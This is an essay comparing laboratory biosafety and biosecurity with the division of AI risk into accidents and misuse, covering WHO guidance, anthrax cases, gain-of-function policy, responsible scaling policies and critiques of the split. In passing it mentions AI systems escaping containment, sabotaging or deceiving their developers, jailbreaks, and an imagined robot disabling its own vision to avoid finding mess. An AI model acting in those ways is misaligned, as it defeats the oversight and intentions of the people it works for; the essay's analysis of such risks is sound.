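# Biosafety and biosecurity as a model for separating AI accident risk from AI misuse risk

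## What biosafety and biosecurity mean in the life sciences

Biosafety and biosecurity both protect against dangerous biological material. Biosafety deals with accidents, such as a technician getting infected by a contaminated needle or a virus escaping through a faulty air filter. Biosecurity deals with theft and deliberate misuse, such as a scientist taking a culture home to poison people. Both terms are used mainly for laboratories, though biosecurity has an older and broader meaning in farming.

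The World Health Organization (WHO) defined both terms in *Biorisk management* (2006), its first guide to laboratory security. Biosafety means the containment methods and working practices that prevent "unintentional exposure to pathogens and toxins, or their accidental release". Laboratory biosecurity means protecting, controlling and accounting for valuable biological materials, to prevent their "unauthorized access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional release". The guide deliberately uses "valuable" to cover vaccine strains and historical collections as well as pathogens, because a laboratory may want to protect harmless materials too.

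When WHO rewrote the guide as *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), it kept the meaning of biosafety but changed biosecurity in two ways. Biosecurity now also covers the protection of technology, information, skills and data, and it now aims to prevent "intentional or accidental" loss, theft, misuse or release. The second change matters more here because it puts accidental release under both biosafety and biosecurity.

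Teachers often summarize the distinction by saying that biosafety is "keeping bad bugs from good people" and biosecurity is "keeping bad people from bad bugs". The slogan appears in *Biosecurity*, a module of the biological weapons tutorial that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, made with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

The slogan conflates two questions, whether anyone meant harm and whether a measure protects people from the microbe or the microbe from people. Some training courses leave out intent and describe only protecting people from pathogens and pathogens from people.

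The two tests usually agree, but they conflict when a courier accidentally loses a box of cultures. By intent, this is a biosafety failure because nobody meant harm, but by direction it is a biosecurity failure because custody of the material broke down. NTI's *What is Biosecurity* limits the word to protection against deliberate misuse and assigns accidental misuse to biosafety. WHO's 2006 definition, by contrast, included "loss" without mentioning motive, and under the 2024 wording the lost box is clearly a biosecurity incident.

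### The work in a laboratory

Biosafety begins with containment. Ventilated cabinets keep aerosols away from workers' faces, autoclaves sterilise waste with steam, and staff train in written procedures for everything from pipetting to spills. Under National Institutes of Health requirements (NIH, 2026), US institutions working with recombinant or synthetic genetic material have thirty days to report a significant accident or illness. They must immediately report an overt exposure in a mid-level laboratory, or even a potential exposure in a high-containment one. The public can obtain these reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

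Biosecurity relies more on record-keeping and controlled access. WHO's 2006 programme includes current inventories with storage locations, a selected list of people with access, plans for how they will use the material, and a record of every transfer and disposal. NTI adds background checks and training against insider threats. Inventories can miss thefts of microbes because microbes multiply and, as WHO points out, nobody can readily detect and count them as one can chemicals or nuclear material. If a thief takes a trace and grows it elsewhere, the inventory may still look correct.

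Different groups also tend to oversee biosafety and biosecurity. According to NTI, laboratories and local authorities set most biosafety rules, while the arms control, security and intelligence communities handle biosecurity under rules set by national governments or international bodies.

Biosafety and biosecurity are much less clearly separated in the building itself. A self-closing door serves both purposes, and so does a backup generator, which runs both the ventilation and the alarms. WHO's 2024 guidance places inventories, access restriction, training and incident reporting in the overlap between the two fields. Protective equipment, engineering controls and operating procedures fall under biosafety alone, and personnel reliability and information security are among the few items that fall under biosecurity alone.

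Biosafety and biosecurity sometimes conflict. Biohazard signs on laboratory doors used to name the agents inside, which helped firefighters but would have been just as useful to a thief. By 2004 WHO was recommending that the sign give only the biosafety level, the responsible investigator and emergency contacts. Locks that keep out intruders can also delay rescue crews, so in 2006 WHO advised planning emergency entry in advance so that the material stays under control throughout.

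### The four biosafety levels

Most laboratories describe their containment with a biosafety level (BSL) from one to four. Each level adds equipment and restrictions to the one below. The standard American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Typical agents | Typical precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, handwashing, basic training |
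| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as *Staphylococcus aureus* | Restricted access during work; safety cabinets for procedures that create splashes or aerosols |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors, all open handling inside cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Agents that cause life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed glove cabinets, in an isolated zone with filtered exhaust |

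The numbered levels are convenient, but they make it easy to choose a level from the microbe alone and overlook the procedure. Growing litres of a bacterium is more dangerous than testing a swab for it. WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* used the four levels in its third edition, in 2004. The fourth edition, in 2020, starts instead from an assessment of the particular job, including the agent, the procedure and the competence of the staff. The assessment leads to one of three sets of measures: core requirements, heightened control measures or maximum containment measures.

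WHO kept tiers but reduced them to three and changed how a laboratory determines which one applies. The top tier still looks much like BSL-4. In 2024 WHO applied the same risk-based approach to biosecurity. American rules have kept the numbered levels. Under the draft biosafety policy that NIH published in August 2026, any incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory is reportable because of the laboratory's level.

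### Why biosafety came first

WHO traces work on laboratory biosafety back to the 1960s and treats biosecurity as more recent. It makes sense that biosafety came first, because laboratory staff were catching the diseases they studied, which gave employers a reason to act even without considering deliberate misuse. In the United States, public worry about genetic engineering gave another reason to act in the 1970s, when NIH issued its first guidelines for research on recombinant DNA.

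According to NTI, governments for most of the twentieth century thought of biological weapons as something other states might build. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans their production and stockpiling. US oversight of non-government laboratories began only in the mid-1990s, with what NTI calls "cursory efforts".

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed envelopes of dried anthrax spores in the United States. The spores infected more than twenty people and killed five, according to Jonathan Tucker, a former United Nations weapons inspector. The US government responded by expanding its Select Agent Program, which lists especially dangerous microbes and toxins. The programme had mainly regulated shipments between laboratories. Legislation in 2002 extended it to possession and use, so a laboratory had to register even if it only stored a listed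 agent, and the FBI began screening people with access to listed agents.

Researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in laboratory accidents in 2003 and 2004, and WHO's member states passed a resolution on laboratory biosafety in 2005. WHO published its biosecurity guide in 2006, when failures of both biosafety and biosecurity were still recent.

### One word for two ideas, and two meanings for one word

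Outside the laboratory, biosecurity can mean protection against biological threats that nobody caused deliberately. NTI traces one of the first definitions to agriculture in the 1980s, and the Food and Agriculture Organization still uses the word for managing risks to human, animal and plant life. These risks include invasive species, crop pests and cattle diseases. For example, a farmer who disinfects boots between barns to avoid spreading a virus is practising biosecurity. NTI reports that this is the main meaning in much of the world, especially in places with large farm sectors such as Southeast Asia.

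The term "biosafety" is used more consistently than "biosecurity", though not quite as uniformly as NTI's tutorial suggests. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, for example, is an environmental treaty that covers the movement of living genetically modified organisms across borders rather than laboratory precautions such as needle handling and air filtration.

Another difficulty is that the sharp distinction between the two nouns is partly a feature of English. WHO noted in 2006 that other languages translate "biosecurity" inconsistently, and several have one ordinary word or term for both ideas, such as German *Biosicherheit*, Spanish *bioseguridad* and Chinese *shengwu anquan*. China's law of that name, which took effect in 2021, is translated as the Biosecurity Law, but it covers both laboratory accidents and bioterrorism. Speakers of these languages can add a phrase to distinguish the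 two ideas, as specialists do.

Managers also have a practical reason to combine biosafety and biosecurity. Biorisk management, the title of WHO's 2006 guide, means handling accidental and deliberate risks in one system, with one assessment and one person responsible for the result. For example, only two laboratories are known to hold stocks of the smallpox virus, and WHO inspects both for biosafety and biosecurity because the virus's return would be a catastrophe whether it leaked or someone stole it. The international standard ISO 35001, published in 2019, gives laboratories a common management system for both. By 2024, WHO was describing the two as inseparable and as a continuum.

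The distinction between biosafety and biosecurity still matters, because a biorisk manager has to know whether to search the freezer for a missing vial or call the police. But the two terms seem better suited to classifying tasks than events, as two anthrax outbreaks show.

### Sverdlovsk and the anthrax letters

Beginning in April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet city that is now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the anthrax had escaped as an aerosol from a military microbiology facility. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues traced where the victims had been. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

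The Sverdlovsk release was an accident that better containment would have prevented, and by that measure it was a biosafety failure. But the anthrax was there because a state had a secret programme to make weapons from it, four years after the convention banning such weapons came into force. Laboratory biosecurity would have done little to stop this, because guards and locks keep outsiders from the stock, and here the owner intended harm. On NTI's broader definition, which covers any deliberate misuse of biology, the programme was a biosecurity problem that killed people through a lapse in biosafety. Whether anyone "meant harm" depends on whether the question is about the release or about the reason for making the spores.

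By contrast, the 2001 anthrax letters were clearly a deliberate attack, but they may not have involved unauthorized access to a pathogen. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, and in 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI is right, the attacker was one of the laboratory workers whom biosafety exists to protect, and he had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax.

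WHO conceded in 2006 that laboratory biosecurity might not have stopped the anthrax letters, but said good records could have helped investigators rule out laboratories and suspects. That seems fair. The attack led to much stricter control over who may hold dangerous agents, but an authorised insider by definition passes most such controls. Protection against insiders also depends on judging whether colleagues are reliable, which is harder to regulate than keeping an inventory.

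### Research that raises both worries

Some experiments raise both biosafety and biosecurity concerns from the start. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to cause harm. Some gain-of-function research is also dual-use. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that a gain of function is, strictly, any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and that such changes often occur naturally. The political debate is about the small part of the field that makes pathogens more dangerous.

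The best-known example dates from 2011, when teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve to spread among people. Critics feared that the new strain would escape, and that someone would use the published method to make the virus and cause harm. These risks need different remedies, since better containment reduces only the risk of escape and withholding the method reduces only the risk of misuse.

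American policy handled these concerns in separate documents, with rules from 2012 and 2014 on dual-use research and guidance from 2017 on potential pandemic pathogens, until a 2024 policy merged them. The merged policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, the White House issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required a replacement policy. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya warned that such research "might leak out by accident". Reason (2025) reported that September that the order's deadlines had passed with no new policy.

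The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July. It defines biosafety and biosecurity separately, much as WHO did in 2006, but its central prohibition uses neither definition. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it evade vaccines, if serious harm to society could result. The prohibition applies regardless of how the harm would come about. The policy's examples of harm include the uncontrolled spread of an agent, and it also counts hazardous information.

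A single independent body reviews proposals that might cross the policy's threshold, and its members must include experts in biosafety, biosecurity and law enforcement. Applicants need a plan with safeguards including cybersecurity, limits on physical access and early disclosure to journals. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", a security measure that has little to do with leaks.

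The policy's drafters describe it as a shift from lists to risk, much like WHO's in 2020. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2012 rules, which applied them to only fifteen named agents. The new policy drops the list of agents, which removes some certainty about what it covers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague to clarify what the government will fund. Allen Segal of ASM, the microbiologists' society, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Those are biosafety measures and a reasonable response to the fear of leaks, but they don't address the recipe problem.

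Much depends on how agencies interpret the text, and its timetable is inconsistent. One passage gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives 180, so the deadline is either November 2026 or January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has its own requirements.

A month after the July policy, NIH proposed the separate biosafety rules mentioned above. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight from engineered genetic material to all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work. The government thus combined accident and misuse in a funding ban but kept biosafety separate for everyday laboratory work. AI systems may likewise cause harm nobody intended, or people may use them to do harm, and several writers have argued for keeping these two risks separate.

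## The case for dividing AI risk the same way

The division between AI accidents and AI misuse seems to have come from philanthropists and machine learning researchers. It closely resembles the division between biosafety and biosecurity, but the early documents don't support the idea that AI writers copied it from biology. Explicit borrowing from biology came later, and it involved other things.

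### Where the split came from

In August 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" in *Future of Life Institute grant*, which explained why it had supported a grant for AI research. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell, used the same words in its overview *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The overview's examples were AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, and a very powerful AI agent whose values conflict with human interests. Open Philanthropy also asked whether methods from other fields might carry over to AI. It suggested international peace and security and nuclear weapons policy, but not biology.

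Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, turned the phrase into named categories in May 2016. His post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined "misuse risks" as those that arise when AI gives terrorists, authoritarians or other power-seekers an enormously powerful technology. "Accident risks" arise when AI systems pursue their assigned goals in unexpected and harmful ways, for example because the goal the programmers wrote down differs from the one they had in mind. He put everything else, such as mass unemployment, under "other risks". The categories helped him decide where to spend money, because he expected the other risks to develop more gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from other funders.

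A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers mostly from Google and OpenAI, defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour that can result from poor design of an AI system. Its example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or disable its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess. The paper compared such accidents with failures in "almost any engineering discipline". It did not cover misuse, which it listed among related problems for other researchers.

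Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei and colleagues credited biology. They were not working independently, because Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, were already scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. Amodei had also trained as a biologist, so biology may have influenced the division. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he moved from biology to AI in the hope of curing diseases, and he did not mention laboratory safety.

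Other dangerous industries had made the same division long before. The International Atomic Energy Agency separates nuclear safety, which covers preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, from nuclear security, which covers theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Reactor operators have to plan for both. Almost any hazardous technology can fail or be misused, so AI writers could easily have drawn the distinction without borrowing it from biology.

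In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the split as "a prevailing approach in the field". They observed that people worried about misuse wanted lessons from experts in other dual-use fields "such as biotechnology", while people worried about accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. So biology was influencing only the misuse side. Biosafety equipment, such as safety cabinets and autoclaves, had little use in preventing AI accidents. People concerned with misuse were discussing whether to review AI research before publication, which biologists had already debated over the bird flu experiments.

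### AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known explicit borrowing from biosafety. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled "loosely" on the American biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

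ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which could give some information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be of practical use. Models would need ASL-3 safeguards if they substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4. It acknowledged that the highest ASLs were for systems nobody had built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with existing pathogens, and compared defining them to "building the airplane while flying it".

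The levels also covered work that a laboratory would assign to biosecurity, although their name suggests only biosafety. One task was to stop customers from misusing a model. Biosafety levels have no equivalent, because laboratories do not give the public access to their pathogens. Another task was to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Anthropic grouped theft under "containment risks" with the possibility that a model might escape on its own during internal use. A laboratory would call the theft a biosecurity failure and the escape a biosafety failure, though some of the same safeguards might help prevent both.

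Also in 2023, contributors to online forums about AI risk proposed applying American laboratory biosafety guidelines to AI companies. Much of the guidance doesn't depend on biology. An AI company, like a laboratory, can assess hazards before starting work, train staff in written procedures and report accidents. But a laboratory can usually look up how a microbe spreads and how ill it makes people, while an AI company has to estimate the dangers of a model it has just trained. Biosafety guidelines would also leave out most misuse, since they are meant to prevent accidents.

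Over the next two years, Anthropic's levels moved further from biosafety and became mostly a form of biosecurity, though they kept a name based on biosafety levels. Under the May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), each level consisted of a Deployment Standard, aimed mainly at misuse, and a Security Standard, aimed at the theft or compromise of models. Anthropic mentioned an AI system subverting its operators' goals as an example of a risk that might require changes to the framework later. It also planned to write a separate case about misaligned goals once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

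Anthropic announced a rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February. The version in force in late 2026 appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The policy now uses the levels only as labels for the protections around existing models. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections" against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. The company no longer defines levels for future models, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". Instead, it wants developers to present a strong argument that the risk from their systems is low.

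By March 2025 Anthropic had concluded that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". WHO had moved away from its four fixed biosafety levels in 2020 for a similar reason. The two organisations may have reached this view independently, and it suggests that numbered levels are hard to maintain once announced.

The ASLs also lacked an outside authority to enforce them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide adequate protections. In 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A laboratory bound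 by its funder's safety rules, by contrast, cannot relax them just because a rival has. Policies like Anthropic's may yet gain more force, since GovAI reports that regulation in California, New York and the European Union already builds on them.

### Different causes, different remedies

There is a good practical argument for separating AI accident risk from misuse risk. Accidents and misuse have different causes, so preventing them takes different evidence, remedies and experts.

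AI accidents and AI misuse call for different safeguards. Amodei and colleagues imagined that a cleaning robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Its makers could reduce this risk by training it in more kinds of buildings, or by teaching it to recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. But if the owner ordered the robot to poison someone, more training in offices would only make it better at carrying out the order. The makers would have to control who can buy the robot, make it refuse certain orders, or watch for suspicious ones.

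Developers also need different tests for accidents and misuse. They can estimate the risk of accidents by trying a system in conditions like those of actual use, although Karnofsky warned that a system might appear safe in testing and then cause trouble when it had more access to the real world. An attacker, however, searches for the conditions in which a system fails, and can repeat any failure they find. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million ordinary conversations may therefore be acceptable if the only worry is accidents, but not if someone can work out how to get that answer every time.

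Anthropic's 2026 policy applies this reasoning. For models that could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers show their models will not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether those people use the model or steal it. Anthropic's own measures include filters on the model's conversations, rewards for people who find ways around them, and intelligence about likely attackers. For misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, the policy recommends that developers show the AI will not carry out sabotage. The relevant evidence covers whether the model could sabotage anything unnoticed, whether it tends to deceive people, and how closely the company monitors it. Even a very good filter on customers' questions would do little to prevent sabotage by a model working inside the company.

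Amodei made much the same distinction in November 2026. He wrote that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside it, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

The split can help funders too. Karnofsky planned to support technical research on accidents and policy analysis on misuse. He worried that people paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to attract attention, which might lead to premature regulation. He also thought that funders could focus more on misuse if accidents turned out to be easy to prevent. Funders would notice that accidents had become less of a concern only if someone tracked the two risks separately.

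Remedies for accidents and misuse can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for faults, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Laboratories had a smaller version of this problem with door signs that named the microbes inside, which warned staff but could also help thieves. A developer that treats accidents and misuse as one kind of risk may overlook this trade-off.

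But the argument supports separate analyses more strongly than it supports separate departments. Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, the policy recommends strong arguments about users, thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves, and someone has to check that these arguments fit together.

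### Intent or direction

People who accept the split sometimes define it differently, especially when they call the two sides "safety" and "security". In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff divide them by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks and misuse. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues divide them by what needs protection, so that safety protects the outside world from the AI system and security protects the system from malicious people.

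Definitions of biosafety and biosecurity also differ over whether to use intent or direction as the test. The two tests lead to different classifications when someone uses a working AI system to hurt somebody else.

| Case | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By what needs protection (Qi and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A self-driving car misjudges the road and hits a cyclist | Safety | Safety |
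| A fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages | Security | Safety |
| A spy steals a model's weights | Security | Security |

Amodei and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by listing "security" and "abuse" separately. Security covered what an adversary could do to a machine learning system, and abuse covered people using such systems to attack or harm others. Lin and colleagues in effect group abuse with security, while Qi and colleagues use a test that groups abuse with accidents.

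The intent test is closer to WHO's 2006 definitions and to how most people talk about accidents and misuse. The protection test is probably easier for engineers to use in advance, because they know whether they are guarding the weights or the public before they know anyone's motives.

Qi and colleagues argue against managing safety and security in isolation, because researchers in the two fields developed their methods separately and each group misses things the other would notice. For example, a model trained to be harmless may still produce harmful answers when an attacker uses a jailbreak, an input that gets it to do what it was trained to refuse. Their position is similar to the approach used in laboratory biorisk management.

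The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on the labour market. Malicious use corresponds roughly to misuse, and malfunctions, which include loss of control, correspond roughly to accidents. The title uses "safety" broadly to cover all three categories, rather than as the opposite of "security".

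*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), another survey, divides the accident side further. It reserves "accidents" for harm that happens without any human or AI realising the consequences, such as harm from a single misplaced character in a program. It counts an AI system that knowingly acts against its developers' intent as misalignment. Karnofsky would have called both accidents, so two people who agree that accidents matter may have very different problems in mind.

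### Who does the work

Governments have also had to choose between "safety" and "security". Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The government also linked the change to its plans for economic growth.

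Critics objected that the renaming narrowed the institute's work. The government had said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was particularly concerned about the loss of attention to bias. A hiring program that marks down women because of its training data is clearly causing unintended harm, so it belongs on the accident side of the split. Kyle said the work of the renamed institute would not change, which seems inconsistent with the government's statement that it would not focus on bias.

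The objection is weaker for more catastrophic accidents. The renamed institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. So "security" in the institute's name covers some risks that involve no malicious person, but leaves out some less severe accidents. Its remit seems to depend more on how severe a risk is than on whether anyone meant harm.

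The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, but did not replace it with "security". In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's assignment still leans towards security, as it evaluates risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems.

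The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has one chapter called "Safety and Security" for developers of the most advanced models. The risks they must consider include weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but also loss of control. Developers who sign the chapter make separate commitments on safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and on security measures, such as protecting its weights from theft. Qi and colleagues draw roughly the same line, which puts misuse by customers under safety. Each developer covers both in a single risk framework, much as a laboratory covers biosafety and biosecurity under biorisk management.

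## The case against dividing AI risk into accident and misuse

Critics of the division argue that two categories are too few, that "accident" is too mild a word for carelessness, and that biology is a poor guide to AI. Few of them deny that AI systems malfunction or that people misuse them.

### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the categories of accident and misuse cover only the last step before a harm, when a person misuses a system or the system behaves in an unintended way. Policymakers who think in these terms tend to look for remedies at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit. But the causes may go back much further, to the competition or incentives that led people to take the risk.

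Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a "structural perspective" to the categories of accident and misuse. Their test is whether a change in one person's or company's behavior, such as an engineer taking more care or a user being less malicious, would have made the harm much less likely. If so, the existing categories work well. If the risk would have stayed about the same, its causes are structural. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

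Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about this, but if the railways did contribute, they did so while working as intended and without being misused. AI might have a similar effect if it became good enough at tracking missiles and submarines. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack would be under pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

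Incentives can also make AI itself more dangerous. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

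In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so poor perception was part of the problem. Uber said it had disabled the brake to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). The NTSB named the backup driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

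The crash doesn't clearly pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, so changing one person's behaviour would have mattered a great deal. But Uber had assigned one person to watch alone over a car that usually drove itself, and another driver might have looked away on another night. The test seems to work better for assessing the risk of a whole testing programme than for a single crash.

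*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian 2024, revised 2025) sorts structural risks by how they start. Some start with social conditions, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. Others start with the technology, as when AI reduces the skill needed for a cyberattack. The third category is feedback loops, as when companies cut corners to keep up with each other, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and the investment intensifies the race. In one of Kilian's examples, distrust of China led the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips, which encouraged a black market and faster Chinese chip development.

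The feedback loops are probably Kilian's most useful addition, because they show how a risk can grow even when each participant responds sensibly to the others. The framework is less helpful for sorting risks. Kilian admits that deciding what came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. A regulator can't use a category that covers most risks to decide which ones need different treatment.

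Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash was partly an accident, and bad incentives made it more likely. If pressure to publish spreads a model that someone then uses for disinformation, the result is still misuse. On this view, structural causes usually help explain accidents and misuse rather than being a third kind of event.

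This reply works for most of the examples, but not all. Clarke and Whittlestone themselves describe a future in which competent, well-meaning companies gradually hand control to AI systems because they can't stay competitive otherwise. That story doesn't end in a particular malfunction or malicious act, so a separate category seems justified. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes one, dividing risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, where "no single agent is at fault". The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because each structural risk may need its own approach.

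Other papers also set structural risks aside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, does not focus on them in its list of risks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents as "mostly theoretical". That may be a fair reason to work on other things first, but these risks are also easy to neglect because no single company can fix them.

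### Whether "accident" hides negligence

One commenter objected to Clarke and Whittlestone calling the Uber crash an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised their decision would make the car less safe. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, makes a similar complaint about AI catastrophes in general. "X-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.

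David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, expects developers to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulate them, because developers don't bear the full cost of the harm they might do. Calling the resulting catastrophe an accident would absolve people who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest that a villain intended it. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger later added to the post that the main objection was to treating the two words as a dichotomy, not to using either one.

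Several researchers replied that people are often to blame for accidents. John Wentworth associated the word "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which he thought was the usual cause in industry. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) gives that worry some support by arguing that AI organisations may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through their internal dynamics.

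Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that blaming developers would make people think developers simply needed to take more care, even though the incentives to take less care would remain.

AI writing is inconsistent about whether an accident can be someone's fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines accidents as failures that happen even though developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices", which rules out negligence. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, attributed accidents to poor design, for which developers can be blamed. Krueger is right that some readers will hear "accident" as "nobody's fault", but a writer can prevent this by adding "negligent" or "avoidable".

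Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that newcomers need some word for harm that nobody wanted. If an AGI, an AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, killed everyone, he wanted to be able to distinguish whether the people who switched it on had intended this. In his experience, the public assumes that talk of AI catastrophe must be about people who intend it, even after repeated explanations. Rob Bensinger agreed that the concepts were natural, though the terminology was not ideal. He would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of an AI, because the dictator's aims make no difference if the AI doesn't carry them out.

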